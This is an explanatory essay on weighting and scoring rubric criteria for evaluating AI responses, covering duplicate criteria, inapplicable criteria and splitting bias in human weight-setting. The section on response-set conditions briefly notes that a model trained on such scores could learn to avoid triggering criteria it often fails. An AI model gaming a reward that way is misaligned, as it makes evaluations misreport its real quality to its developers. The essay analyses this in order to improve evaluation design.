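Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that a weighting cannot satisfy symmetry, fairness among near-copies and what they call class continuity all at once. Class continuity goes beyond locality by requiring that, when near-copies of an item join the list, their combined weight stays close to the weight of the original.

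The counterexample can be restated with criteria. With one criterion about tone and one about the market figure, symmetry gives each a weight of 1/2. Three near-copies then replace the market criterion. Two differ from each other by a comma, and the third is worded slightly differently. Class continuity treats the two that differ by a comma as a single item. That item and the third criterion split the market figure's half equally, so each gets 1/4. The pair then splits its 1/4, so each of its members gets 1/8.

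In a second version of the list, the three market criteria all differ from each other by the same small amount, so by symmetry each has a weight of 1/6. As the differences in wording shrink towards zero, the two lists become practically identical, yet the third criterion has a weight of 1/4 on the first list and 1/6 on the second. Even within the first list, two almost identical criteria have weights of 1/4 and 1/8.

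Locality avoids the contradiction because it requires only the distant item, the tone criterion, to keep the same weight, which is 1/2 in both versions. Weight can move freely among the three criteria near the market figure, so the third criterion's weight can fall from 1/4 until all three have about 1/6.

For Euclidean spaces, which use ordinary straight-line distance in any number of dimensions, Berriaud and Wattenhofer construct a family of functions and prove that they satisfy all five axioms. Their method draws a ball of the same radius *r* around every item. Where balls overlap, the shared volume is split equally among the items whose balls contain it. An item's weight is its share of the total volume covered by the balls. Only items closer than 2*r* have overlapping balls, so adding a near-copy affects only its neighbourhood.

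For example, if three items lie on a line at 0, 1 and 10, and *r* is 1, each item covers an interval of length 2, and the first two intervals overlap by 1. The items at 0 and 1 each receive one unit of votes of their own and half of the shared unit, 1.5 in total, while the item at 10 receives 2. The weights are therefore 30%, 30% and 40%. If the first two items were identical, the weights would be 25%, 25% and 50%, and if they were far apart, each item would get a third. As two criteria become more alike, their weights move smoothly from two full shares towards one share split between them.

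A second theorem extends the result to averages over several radii, so an author doesn't have to choose just one. The proof doesn't carry over to every kind of distance. For instance, if distance is the sum of the differences along each axis, the same construction breaks the symmetry axiom. Calculating the weights exactly is probably impractical for long lists, but Berriaud and Wattenhofer give sampling methods that estimate them to any chosen accuracy.

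The largest gap for rubrics is that the user must supply the distance between criteria. The axioms guarantee sensible weights for a given distance, but they do not determine which distance is right. One option is to measure distance by meaning, for example by using a language model to turn each criterion into coordinates. This is meant to catch duplicates, but it may place "states the right dose" close to "states a wrong dose". Another option is to count the responses on which two criteria receive different verdicts. Correlated criteria are then close together and lose weight as if they were duplicates. Whitened weights, which discount criteria whose verdicts correlate, have the same weakness.

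### Reasons to keep overlapping criteria

Psychologists often put several similar questions in one questionnaire so that random errors cancel out. Duplicate criteria in a rubric might reduce the effect of a judge's mistakes in the same way. To estimate the benefit, suppose a rubric has four equally weighted concerns and the judge gets each verdict wrong 16% of the time, roughly the error rate of the best judge in the *LIFESEARCH* study. Suppose first that all the judge's errors are independent.

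| Criteria for concern 1 | Share of concern 1 | Random error in one response's score |
|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 18.3 points |
| Three duplicates sharing one weight | 25% | 16.7 points |
| Three duplicates at full weight | 50% | 15.0 points |

The errors are standard deviations. Full-weight duplicates reduce random error the most, because the score then averages six equally weighted verdicts. But they also shift the score systematically by doubling the share of concern 1. If Model A performs on every prompt as it did on the business plan, where it failed concern 1, its expected score falls by 17 points even with this imperfect judge. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the random error to between 1.5 and 1.8 points but does not reduce the 17-point fall. Letting the duplicates share one weight gives about half the reduction in random error without the systematic shift.

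The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic, because a judge that misreads a response will often make the same mistake on two criteria that measure the same thing. If it always does, three full-weight duplicates raise the random error to 21.2 points, which is worse than with a single criterion. The evaluator could instead average several different judges' verdicts on one criterion, which wouldn't change the criterion's weight. One advantage of duplicates over this approach is that different wordings can cancel errors that a particular phrase causes.

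Another argument is that repetition carries information. When several people write criteria independently, a point that most of them name may matter more than a point that only one person names. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) rely partly on this argument in *Many Voices, One Reward*. They prompt a language model to write criteria in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. In each role, the model typically writes three to seven criteria and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. They then pool the lists and delete a criterion only if its text exactly matches an earlier one, keeping the first copy with its original weight.

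Fu and colleagues do not merge similar criteria, because having a language model merge them would add another judgement with its own biases, and merging might weaken a point on which several roles agree. One of their example rubrics has two criteria that overlap. The question asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. One criterion requires the response to acknowledge that covering every company is impractical and to set limits, and another requires it to acknowledge if the request is too broad or infeasible. Together they carry 6 of the 25 points, or 24%. As a single criterion with a weight of 3, they would carry 3 of 22, or 14%.

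The paper tests the alternative by having a language model merge overlapping criteria, then measuring how often the rubric scores rank a better response above worse ones. Merging lowered this accuracy for all three Qwen2.5 models in the results table, by 5.0 to 6.5 percentage points on the RewardBench-2 test and by 8.0 to 13.2 on JudgeBench. The paper reports an even larger drop for two GPT models.

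This is evidence against that merging step, but it doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. The instructions also told the model to delete both members of any contradictory pair and to return no more than 20 criteria, although five roles with up to seven criteria each can produce 35. A shorter list also makes ties between responses more likely, and RewardBench-2 counts a tie as a failure. A test of overlap alone would keep every criterion and change only the weights of the duplicates.

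The five roles may also not be independent, because all five are prompts to the same model and each includes the same sample response. The linguist and the AI researcher are both told to check calibration, and the domain expert is asked whether the response "know[s] what it doesn't know". If all three then write criteria about certainty, their agreement comes partly from their instructions.

Another of the paper's experiments suggests that repetition contributes less than variety. With the smallest Qwen2.5 model, rubrics from one general-purpose prompt reached 40.3% accuracy on RewardBench-2. Running that prompt five times and pooling the results raised accuracy to 43.9%, while the five roles reached 51.2%. On JudgeBench the figures were 40.9%, 45.1% and 55.1%. The pooled rubrics probably included some new criteria as well as repeated ones, so even the smaller gain may not come from repetition.

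The argument is stronger when the authors are independent. Even then, how often a point comes up depends on how easily people think of it as well as how much it matters. Most doctors reviewing a response about a common illness might mention rest and fluids, while only one notices a dangerous drug interaction. An evaluator can merge the duplicates, record how many authors named the point, and consider that number when deciding what the merged criterion is worth.

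## What happens when some criteria do not apply

The criterion "The response corrects the wrong market figure" makes sense only because the plan contains a wrong figure. If the evaluator uses her list for 100 business plans, many of them will have no wrong figure, and for those plans neither "met" nor "not met" is right. She has to decide how a conditional criterion like this affects the score when its condition fails.

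### Three ways to score a criterion that does not apply

Suppose a list has ten equally weighted criteria. Four of them do not apply to a response, and the response meets three of the other six. If the evaluator leaves the four out, the score is 3/6, or 50%. If she counts them as met, it is 7/10, or 70%. If she counts them as unmet, it is 3/10, or 30%.

| Met, out of the six that apply | Leave the four out | Count them as met | Count them as unmet |
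|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Let *q* be the share of the criteria that apply and *S* the score on those criteria alone. Leaving out the criteria that don't apply gives *S*, counting them as unmet gives *qS*, and counting them as met gives *qS* + (1 − *q*). The last two scores differ by 1 − *q*, here 40 percentage points, however good the response is.

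On a single prompt where the same criteria apply to every model, all three treatments rank the models in the same order. Counting the inapplicable criteria either way only multiplies the gaps between models by *q*. The order can change when the evaluator averages over prompts. Suppose all ten criteria apply to one prompt and only two apply to another. Model C meets six of ten and two of two, and Model D meets eight of ten and one of two.

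| Treatment | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 80% | 65% |
| Count as met | 80% | 85% |
| Count as unmet | 40% | 45% |

Model C wins only if the evaluator leaves out the inapplicable criteria. Each of the two applicable criteria on the second prompt is then worth 50 points of that prompt's score, compared with 10 under the other treatments. The choice between averaging and pooling involves the same trade-off.

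### Scoring rules for "cannot assess"

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source grading software that gives the judge a third verdict, "cannot assess". The user chooses one of four strategies for scoring it. Let *P* be the points earned on the criteria with a clear verdict, *W* the total weight of those criteria, and *U* the weight of the criteria the judge could not assess. If all the weights are positive, the strategies work as follows.

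| Strategy | Score | Example with ten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| SKIP (the default) | *P*/*W* | 50% |
| PARTIAL, with credit *c* | (*P* + *cU*)/(*W* + *U*) | 50% if *c* = 0.5 |
| FAIL | *P*/(*W* + *U*) | 30% |
| ZERO | presumably *P*/(*W* + *U*) | 30% |

SKIP and PARTIAL give the same score here only because the response met exactly half of the other criteria. If it had met five of the six, SKIP would give 83% and PARTIAL 70%, because half credit for the inapplicable criteria pulls scores towards 50%. None of the four names refers specifically to counting an inapplicable criterion as met, but PARTIAL would do this with *c* set to 1.

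The paper mentions ZERO but doesn't explain how it differs from FAIL. For a positive criterion, both should add no points. They may differ for penalty criteria, where a value of 0 means no deduction, while a failure could mean that the deduction applies.

"Cannot assess" and "does not apply" are different situations, although the same software option often handles both. The judge instructions in a later version of Autorubric reserve "cannot assess" for cases such as a missing attachment or garbled text. The criterion still applies in these cases, and a judge who had the missing attachment could give a verdict. Counting such criteria first as unmet and then as met therefore gives the lowest and highest values that the true score could have. For a response with four unassessable criteria, an evaluator could accurately report a score "between 30% and 70%". When a criterion does not apply, there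 is no missing verdict for such a range to account for.

A score that leaves out some items is easier to interpret when the evaluator reports how many she left out. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, applies this practice to whole test items, which it calls samples. In its example with four samples, one is correct, one is incorrect, the scorer crashes on the third, and it returns no score for the fourth. The software reports an accuracy of 50%, based on the two scored samples. It also reports how many samples were scored (two) and unscored (one), and records the crash separately, so a reader can see that the accuracy covers only half the samples.

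### How wording decides the treatment

An evaluator can choose one of the three treatments without noticing, simply by the way she words a criterion. Suppose she wants the sources in a response to be sound, and a response cites none. Each of these versions treats it differently:

- "The response cites a source that supports its market estimate" is not met.
- "The response cites no source that fails to support its claim" is met.
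- "If the response cites a source, the source supports the claim" does not apply.

Even the third version is risky if the judge can answer only "met" or "not met". In formal logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a judge who reads the criterion literally might mark it as met when it doesn't apply.

The second version is a prohibition, so a blank response satisfies it, just as it avoids every penalty. Rao and Callison-Burch instruct the judge to confirm that the restricted content is absent, which is the correct way to read a prohibition. But if five of ten honesty criteria are prohibitions, a one-line greeting scores 50% without giving the user any information.

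In Autorubric, a rubric made up only of penalties starts at 100% and loses points in proportion to the penalties incurred. The same rule applies when SKIP removes every positive criterion, which can make the score jump. For example, if a rubric has one positive criterion and one penalty, a response that fails the positive criterion and avoids the penalty scores 0%. If the judge instead returns "cannot assess" for the positive criterion, only the penalty remains and the score becomes 100%. If the judge cannot assess the penalty either, no criteria remain and the score is 0% again.

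The results of the cancer-care study, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, fit this account of prohibitions. The study put the same clinical questions to 30 models in broad, focused and detailed forms, with the patient records and criteria held constant. The detailed prompts, which listed the points a response should cover, improved the quality of the models' decisions, but scores for faithfulness to the record and for safety fell. The faithfulness criteria penalise claims that the record does not support, so a response that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to fail them. The study also found that detailed prompts sometimes led models to make unsupported judgements about cancer stage or treatment side effects.

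Those unsupported judgements are real faults and deserve a lower score. The problem is comparing that score with one from a model that kept full marks for faithfulness because it never attempted the judgement. The study did not vary response length separately, so we cannot tell how much of the fall came from longer responses and how much from prompts that encouraged guessing.

Whether a response that cites no sources deserves credit depends on what the evaluator is concerned about. A user who never asked for sources loses little without them, so the prohibition may be reasonable. If the evaluator thinks a market estimate needs a source, she needs a positive criterion that requires one.

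### When the prompt sets the condition

Whether some criteria apply depends only on the prompt. For example, a criterion about a wrong market figure applies only if the business plan contains one. The evaluator can check this before any model responds and remove the criterion from the lists for plans without such an error. All models are then scored on the same criteria, with the same denominator, on each prompt.

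For the cancer-care study, three specialists in radiation oncology wrote reusable templates, each with rules about when it applied. For each patient and stage of care, the study turned a conditional template into a criterion only if documented facts about the patient supported it. It used only information available at that stage, so a later test result could not add a criterion. After the specialists reviewed the criteria, the study had 17,688 for 941 clinical tasks, an average of 18.8 per task.

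Using the same denominator for every model on a task makes comparisons between models fair, but comparisons between tasks need more care. The study has about five decision-quality criteria per task. With equal weights, adding a sixth criterion that a model fails would lower its score from 100% to 83%. If tasks about complicated patients have more conditional criteria, and those criteria are harder than average, these tasks will produce lower scores even from a model that handles the common requirements equally well for all patients.

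Conditions set by the prompt can also remove a whole group of criteria. Madad (2025), in *InvisibleBench*, tested four models on 17 scripted conversations with people who care for a relative. Each conversation receives scores on up to five dimensions: safety (20% of the weight), compliance with rules on medical advice (15%), sensitivity to trauma (15%), belonging (34%) and memory (16%). A short conversation gives a model little to remember, so some dimensions are missing from some scenarios. The benchmark then divides each remaining weight by the sum of the remaining weights:

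$$\tilde{w}_d = \frac{w_d}{\sum_{j \in D_s} w_j}$$

Here *D<sub>s</sub>* is the set of dimensions present in scenario *s*, and *w<sub>d</sub>* is the original weight of dimension *d*. The final score is the sum of each dimension's score multiplied by its new weight. If memory is missing, the other weights add up to 84%, so the weight of safety rises from 20% to 23.8% and that of belonging from 34% to 40.5%.

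Suppose a model averages 70% on the other four dimensions, using their original weights, and would score 92% on memory. Its overall score is 73.5% if the scenario includes memory and 70% if it doesn't. Leaving memory out of the calculation is more sensible than counting it as unmet, which would lower the score to 58.8% for something the scenario never tested.

The published weights do not show how often a dimension is present. Five of the 17 scenarios are in the short tier, with three to five turns. If all five leave out memory, the other twelve give it its full 16% weight, and every scenario counts equally, memory's average weight is 11.3%. For memory to account for 16% of the overall result, its weight in the longer scenarios would have to be higher.

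Madad wrote the user's messages in advance, so a model's replies cannot steer the conversation away from a subject that would make more criteria apply. With a live or simulated user, early replies could change what the user says next, and therefore which criteria apply.

### When the response sets the condition

"If the response cites a source, the source supports the claim" has a condition that the model controls. A model that cites nothing is never tested on it. To see what the model stands to gain or lose, let *S* be its score on *N* other equally weighted criteria, and let *p* be the probability that a source it cites will be sound. Citing a source changes its expected score by these amounts:

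| Treatment when the response cites nothing | Expected change from citing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out | (*p* − *S*)/(*N* + 1) | −1 point |
| Count as met | (*p* − 1)/(*N* + 1) | −6 points |
| Count as unmet | *p*/(*N* + 1) | +14 points |

The example uses Model A's score of 75% on the original four criteria and assumes that its sources are sound 70% of the time. Citing sources can never raise the score if a response that cites nothing counts as meeting the criterion, and can never lower it if such a response counts as failing, even when the sources are nearly always wrong.

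If the criterion for sound sources is left out when a response cites nothing, citing raises a model's expected score only if its sources are sound more often than it meets the other criteria on average. A model that scores 90% on the other criteria lowers its expected score by citing sources that are sound 80% of the time, while a model that scores 40% raises its expected score by citing sources that are sound half the time. This threshold does not depend on how much a bad source would harm the user. The effect is more serious if a developer uses the score as a reward in training, because the model can then learn to avoid triggering criteria it often fails.

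A model can also avoid criteria by failing an earlier one. *SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on building complete business applications from written specifications. It has 5,370 checks for 30 applications, and many checks have prerequisites. If a prerequisite fails, the benchmark marks the later check as skipped. This is a reasonable response to overlap, since one basic error, such as a broken login, could otherwise count against the agent dozens of times.

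Removing skipped checks from the denominator could give a higher score to an agent that passes fewer checks. Suppose an application has ten checks, six of which need a working login. The first agent passes three basic checks but fails the login check, so the other six are skipped. The second agent passes the same three checks and the login check, then passes three of the remaining six. With skipped checks removed, the first agent scores 75% (three of four) and the second scores 70% (seven of ten).

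| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave skipped checks out | 3/4 = 75% | 7/10 = 70% |
| Keep them in the denominator | 3/10 = 30% | 7/10 = 70% |

The second application does everything the first does and more, yet it scores lower when the evaluator leaves out the skipped checks. A model that does at least as well as another on every criterion cannot lose its lead through splitting, but this holds only when both are scored on the same criteria.

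The published figures suggest that skipped checks still count in SaaSBench's main score. Ren and colleagues also report node coverage, the share of all checks that an agent passes. For all 16 combinations of agent software and model, the main score and node coverage are within 2.2 percentage points of each other. Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest main score, 20.68%, and its node coverage is 18.50%. In a separate analysis of 480 parts of the applications, the software never ran stably in 63.5% of cases, so many later checks must have had a failed prerequisite. If the main score left those checks out, it should be well above node coverage. The label "skipped" is still useful, because a developer can see from it that a feature went untested.

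Whether a criterion applies can also depend on the verdict on another criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch use a set of graded chemistry exams in which one question has eight criteria. A full explanation of how potential energy relates to ionisation energy earns 1.97 points under one criterion, and a partial explanation earns 0.99 under another. The eight weights add up to 8.89 points, but the highest score of any student is 7.9. That is the total without the partial-explanation criterion, so the graders evidently awarded one or the other. If the denominator includes both, a perfect answer scores only 89%. The denominator should be the highest total that a single response can reach, which is 7.9 here.

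Neither criterion mentions this condition, and Autorubric sends each criterion to the judge separately. On the partial-explanation criterion, the judge agreed with the human graders in only 15.6% of 32 cases. When they disagreed, it had usually given credit where they had not. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to a general difficulty with partial credit. The hidden condition may be a simpler explanation, because a judge that sees only the words "partially explains" could reasonably give credit for a full explanation.

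### Better on both kinds of criteria, lower overall

When a model's responses determine how many criteria apply, the model can do better than another on every kind of criterion and still have a lower total score. Suppose an evaluator tests two models on 100 prompts. An easy criterion requires each response to indicate its level of certainty, and it applies to every response. Another requires a cited source to support the claim, and it applies only to responses that cite one. Model A cites a source in all 100 responses, and Model B in only ten.

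| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy criterion | 90 of 100 (90%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Conditional criterion | 50 of 100 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| All applicable criteria | 140 of 200 (70%) | 89 of 110 (80.9%) |

Model A does better on both criteria, but Model B leads by 10.9 percentage points overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

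Each total is a weighted average of two percentages, and the weights depend on how often each criterion applied. For Model A, the easy criterion and the conditional one each have half the weight. For Model B, the easy criterion has 91% of the weight and the conditional one 9%, so its poor result with sources hardly affects the total. If Model B kept the same pass rates but increased its citations to 50, it would meet 105 of 150 criteria, or 70%, and tie with Model A.

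Fixed weights prevent the reversal. If the evaluator weights the two criteria equally for both models, Model A scores (90 + 50)/2, or 70%, and Model B scores (85 + 40)/2, or 62.5%. Any other fixed weights would also put Model A ahead, because it is better on both criteria. Averaging per-response scores does not prevent the reversal. If Model B meets the easy criterion equally often with and without a source, its per-response average is about 82.8%, even higher than its pooled score.

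Fixed weights can make scores less precise, because a criterion keeps its full weight even when it has few verdicts. Model B's 40% is based on only ten verdicts, so its standard error is about 15 percentage points, compared with 5 for Model A's 50%. The difference of 7.5 points between the weighted scores has a standard error of about 8.5, so it could easily be due to chance. More prompts, especially ones that ask for a source, would reduce these standard errors.

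The two pass rates may also come from different kinds of task. Model B might cite sources only on familiar subjects, where sound ones are easy to find, and 40% would then overstate its ability. Comparing the models only on prompts where both cite a source removes much of this difference, but there are just ten of these. If Model B never cited a source, its pass rate would be 0/0, which is undefined whatever the weights. The evaluator would again have to leave the criterion out, count it as met or count it as unmet. Reporting separately how often each model cites sources keeps the effect of that decision from being hidden in the total.

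### Whether a judge can tell when a criterion applies

All these calculations assume that the judge correctly identifies when a criterion applies. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this assumption on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, each scored on six criteria. The specificity criterion has a "not applicable" option for questions that don't call for concrete recommendations, such as a request for a definition. Gemini-3-Flash was the judge, and the model that wrote the conversations also supplied the reference labels.

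| | Judge: not applicable | Judge: applicable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: not applicable | 6 | 3 |
| Reference: applicable | 10 | 81 |

The judge chose "not applicable" 16 times, against nine times in the reference labels, and only six of those 16 were correct. Its overall agreement with the labels was 87%, lower than the 91% it would have reached by never choosing "not applicable". Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Chance alone would produce 77.9% agreement here, so kappa is (87 − 77.9)/(100 − 77.9), or 0.412.

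Under SKIP, each of these 13 errors changes a denominator. The six criteria have a total weight of 43, of which specificity has 6. If the judge wrongly leaves specificity out, the denominator falls to 37, and the score changes by

$$\frac{6(S - v)}{43}$$

where *S* is the score on the other five criteria and *v* is the value that the response deserved for specificity. A response that deserves full marks on everything else and zero for specificity rises from 86% to 100%. One that deserves 50% on everything else and full marks for specificity falls from 57% to 50%. If the judge wrongly includes the criterion, the denominator is too large, and the score includes a value for something that should not have counted.

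The effect on an average depends on which cases the judge leaves out. A comparison of the published label counts shows that the judge wrongly excluded ten responses, five with the reference label "somewhat vague" and five with "moderately specific". Leaving these out raises the average for specificity, calculated from the reference labels, only from 56.4% over all 91 applicable cases to 57.2%. If the judge had instead excluded ten of the 13 "very vague" responses, the average would have risen to 63.4%.

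This evidence is limited because it comes from one criterion and one judge, and with only nine inapplicable cases, a few different verdicts would change kappa considerably. The applicability labels seem fairly stable. A second round of annotation on 50 of the conversations matched the original applicability labels every time, although only three of those cases were "not applicable".

In this test, applicability depended on the user's question, yet the judge decided it separately for each conversation. If several models answered the same question, the judge could leave specificity out for one and include it for another, giving them denominators of 37 and 43. An evaluator can prevent this by deciding whether a criterion applies once per prompt, before any model responds, as the cancer-care study did. When applicability depends on the response, the judge has to decide each time. The evaluator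 can then check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, starting with the responses where it left a criterion out.

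## Experiments on people who assign weights

The evaluator of the business plan would have to give each of her four criteria about certainty a weight of 0.25 to keep their total weight the same as before the split. Since the 1980s, decision researchers have tested whether people make this adjustment when they set weights themselves. On average, people adjust too little, so a concern gets more total weight when it is split into more criteria. Researchers call this splitting bias.

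The experiments come from decision analysis, a method for choosing between options such as flats or power plants. An analyst scores each option on several attributes, multiplies the scores by weights and adds up the results, which is the same arithmetic as a rubric. An attribute corresponds to a criterion, and an objective, which groups related attributes, corresponds to a concern. A diagram of objectives and their attributes is called a value tree.

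In non-hierarchical weighting, people weight all the attributes at once, and an objective's weight is the sum of its attributes' weights. In hierarchical weighting, they weight the objectives first and then the attributes within each one, and the analyst multiplies the two weights. If an objective gets 70% and one of its attributes gets half of that, the attribute's final weight is 35%. Experts who give points to each criterion on a list are using the non-hierarchical method. *MBABench-2.0* uses the hierarchical method, since it fixes the weight of each category in advance.

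### Weighting a concern whole and in parts

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked subjects to assign weights in value trees with three objectives. The trees described these objectives with three, four, five or six attributes, so some objectives appeared in more detail than others. Subjects gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts.

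The bias appeared with several weighting techniques. It was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from holistic judgements than when subjects weighted the attributes separately, as rubric authors usually do. Weber and colleagues suggest that attributes come to mind more easily when the tree spells them out.

The thesis summary *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) reports average weights from a later experiment, which used a tree with two objectives. When subjects weighted the objectives without splitting them into attributes, the second objective received 47%. When they weighted two attributes for the first objective and four for the second, the second objective's attributes received 64% in total. Equal weights for all six attributes would have given those four 67%.

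The bias favours whichever objective has more detail, so it can't be explained by subjects realising, on seeing the parts, that an objective mattered more than they had thought. That could be true of the second objective alone, but people can't underrate all their objectives at once.

### Starting from equal weights

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose that people anchor and adjust. They start by dividing the weight equally among the attributes in each part of the tree, then move towards the weights they actually believe in, but stop too soon. A simple formula, reconstructed here from that description, expresses the idea for a single list:

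$$\hat{W} = \lambda\,\frac{m}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,T$$

Here *n* is the number of criteria on the list, *m* is the number that belong to one concern, and *T* is the share of the weight the author thinks that concern deserves. *Ŵ* is the share she gives it. *λ* measures how strongly she holds on to equal weights, from 0 (she adjusts fully) to 1 (she doesn't adjust at all).

Suppose two concerns deserve 50% each, and an author splits one of them into three criteria. The list now has four criteria, so equal weights would give the split concern 75%. If she moves halfway from equal weights to the weights she believes in, *λ* is 0.5 and the split concern gets 62.5%. This halves the distortion, but the other concern still gets only 37.5%.

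Partial adjustment may not be enough to preserve a ranking. When concern 1 of the business-plan list is split into four parts, equal weights give it 57.1% of the points instead of 25%. An evaluator who moves halfway back to 25% gives it 41.1%. Model A, which fails concern 1 and meets the other three, then scores 58.9%, still below Model B, which meets concerns 1 and 2 and scores 60.7%. The evaluator would have to correct more than 53% of the distortion to rank Model A first again.

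Jacobi and Hobbs tested their model on employees of an electric utility, who weighted environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the electricity system. Each employee gave one set of weights hierarchically and another non-hierarchically. The differences fitted the anchor-and-adjust account, and the researchers used the model to estimate what the weights would have been without the bias. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the model, and nobody can check them against an employee's true weights because those can't be observed. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) note in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* that when two methods produce different weights, we cannot know which set better reflects a person's opinions.

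Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, attribute splitting bias to people's general tendency to spread weights, values or probabilities fairly evenly over whatever categories they are given.

### Averages and individuals

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that the early experiments drew conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups. Averages tend towards equal weights even when no individual weights things equally. If one person splits the weight 80/20 between two objectives and another splits it 20/80, the average is 50/50.

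In the experiment with the two objectives, the group's average weight for the second objective rose from 47% when it was whole to 64% when it was split into four parts. Individual results could differ greatly from this average. One subject was almost perfectly consistent, giving the objective 77% when it was whole and 79% when it was split.

The objection is a good reason to doubt that an average close to equal weights shows what people start from. It is a weaker argument against splitting bias itself, because if every subject had given the parts the same total weight as the whole, the two averages would also have been identical. Some subjects must have raised the second objective's weight considerably, although the averages do not show how many.

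In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001) found that dividing an attribute could either raise or lower the weight an individual gave it. The anchor-and-adjust formula doesn't allow for this, because a concern's share of an equally weighted list never falls when an author splits it. Some of the decreases may be ordinary inconsistency between two attempts at the same task, but the researchers also suggest that people mostly express the order of importance and don't adjust their numbers enough to show how much more important one attribute is than another. The analyst then normalises the numbers to add up to 100%, which turns rough rankings into precise-looking weights.

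Pöyhönen gives an example with four attributes. In one technique, people start by giving 10 points to the least important attribute, and a person might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. In another, they start by giving 100 points to the most important, and the same person might answer 70, 80, 90 and 100. The attributes rank in the same order, but after normalisation the top one has 50% of the weight in the first case and 29% in the second.

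Splitting a concern into several criteria gives it more positions in the ranking. For example, an author might always give 10 points to the least important item, 20 to the next and 30 to the one after that. If she cares about accuracy and tone, she could assign weights twice, once with accuracy as a single criterion and once with it split into two.

| What she thinks accuracy deserves | Share as one criterion | Points in two parts | Share in two parts |
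|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (parts worth 45% and 35%) | 67% | 30 and 20, with 10 for tone | 83% |
| 60% (parts worth 35% and 25%) | 67% | 20 and 10, with 30 for tone | 50% |

In the first row, both parts of accuracy still outrank tone, so splitting accuracy raises its share. In the second row, tone outranks each part, so splitting lowers accuracy's share. The author ranks everything correctly in both rows. If people weight criteria this way, no single correction factor can undo the effect of a split.

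### Instruction and practice

Warning people about the bias may help, though the evidence is mixed. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested instruction and training in a real case of lake and river regulation. University students and local residents weighted the attributes using value trees with different structures. Most students avoided the bias, but nearly all the residents showed it. The total weight the residents gave grew in proportion to the number of sub-attributes, which, taken literally, means they made no adjustment at all (*λ* = 1).

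The residents' results are more worrying than the students', because the decision affected the residents and an analyst would want their opinions. The students' success is also hard to interpret. According to Marttunen and colleagues, some students treated the experiment as a calculation exercise and aimed to minimise the bias. A rubric author could do the same calculation deliberately, but someone has to tell her it is needed.

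All these experiments asked people to weight attributes for research. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000), in *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting*, were surprised that reports of real decisions never mentioned such biases, and suspected that analysts had ignored them. Marttunen and colleagues later looked for signs of bias in 61 published environmental and energy decisions, with 230 sets of weights.

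Marttunen and colleagues could not test splitting bias directly, since that requires people to weight the same concern both whole and in parts. Most of the decisions also used hierarchical weighting, in which a different bias can occur. If one objective has two attributes, another has five, and all seven are equally important, the second objective should get 71% of the weight. A person who starts from 50/50 and adjusts only halfway towards that figure gives it 61%, so each of its attributes gets 12% and each attribute of the smaller objective gets 20%. Marttunen and colleagues call this asymmetry bias. It gives an attribute less weight when its objective is divided into more parts, whereas in non-hierarchical weighting, dividing a concern into more parts increases the concern's total weight.

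Of 103 sets of weights from trees with uneven branches, 71% gave more weight per attribute to the smallest branch than to the largest. In about a third, the two branches had roughly equal total weights. Asymmetry bias would produce this pattern, but an analyst may also put an attribute in a branch with few others because it is important. The 103 sets are also not independent, as they came from only 23 decisions.

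The study found no evidence that people give equal weights. Among decisions with two to four main objectives, the lowest weight averaged 15% and the highest 43%. Under the formula, no item can receive less than *λ*/*n*, so with three objectives and a lowest weight of 15%, *λ*, which measures how far people stick to equal weights, can be at most 0.45. The assumption in the examples above that people move only halfway from equal weights may therefore be too pessimistic for people taking part in a real decision with an analyst's help.

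### Points on a rubric

Experts who assign points to criteria face much the same task as the subjects in the non-hierarchical experiments. They see a list and give each item a number, and the scoring formula divides by the total. Software usually does this division later, so the experts may never see what percentage of the score each concern gets.

Many rubrics also use scales that make it difficult to fully correct the weights when a criterion is split. With the fixed labels that Gunjal and colleagues used, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, but splitting it into four gives a total of at least 1.2, even if every part gets the lowest label. *PRBench* uses whole-number weights, so splitting a 3-point criterion into four gives a total of at least 4 points.

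An author's weights also depend on the question the author is answering. In decision analysis, an attribute's weight should reflect the difference between the worst and best options on that attribute. If a buyer is choosing between flats that cost nearly the same, cost deserves little weight, however much the buyer cares about money. People tend to neglect this difference when an analyst just asks how important an attribute is, and Morton and Fasolo refuse to answer such questions because they consider them meaningless.

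A criterion's weight should reflect how much better a response is if it meets the criterion than if it does not. An expert might give 8 points to "The response spells the company's name correctly" because accuracy is important, although a misspelling does little harm. If she weights every small part of accuracy by the importance of accuracy in general, the total weight on accuracy grows each time a criterion is split. Asking her how much worse the response would be if it failed only that criterion should reduce the problem.

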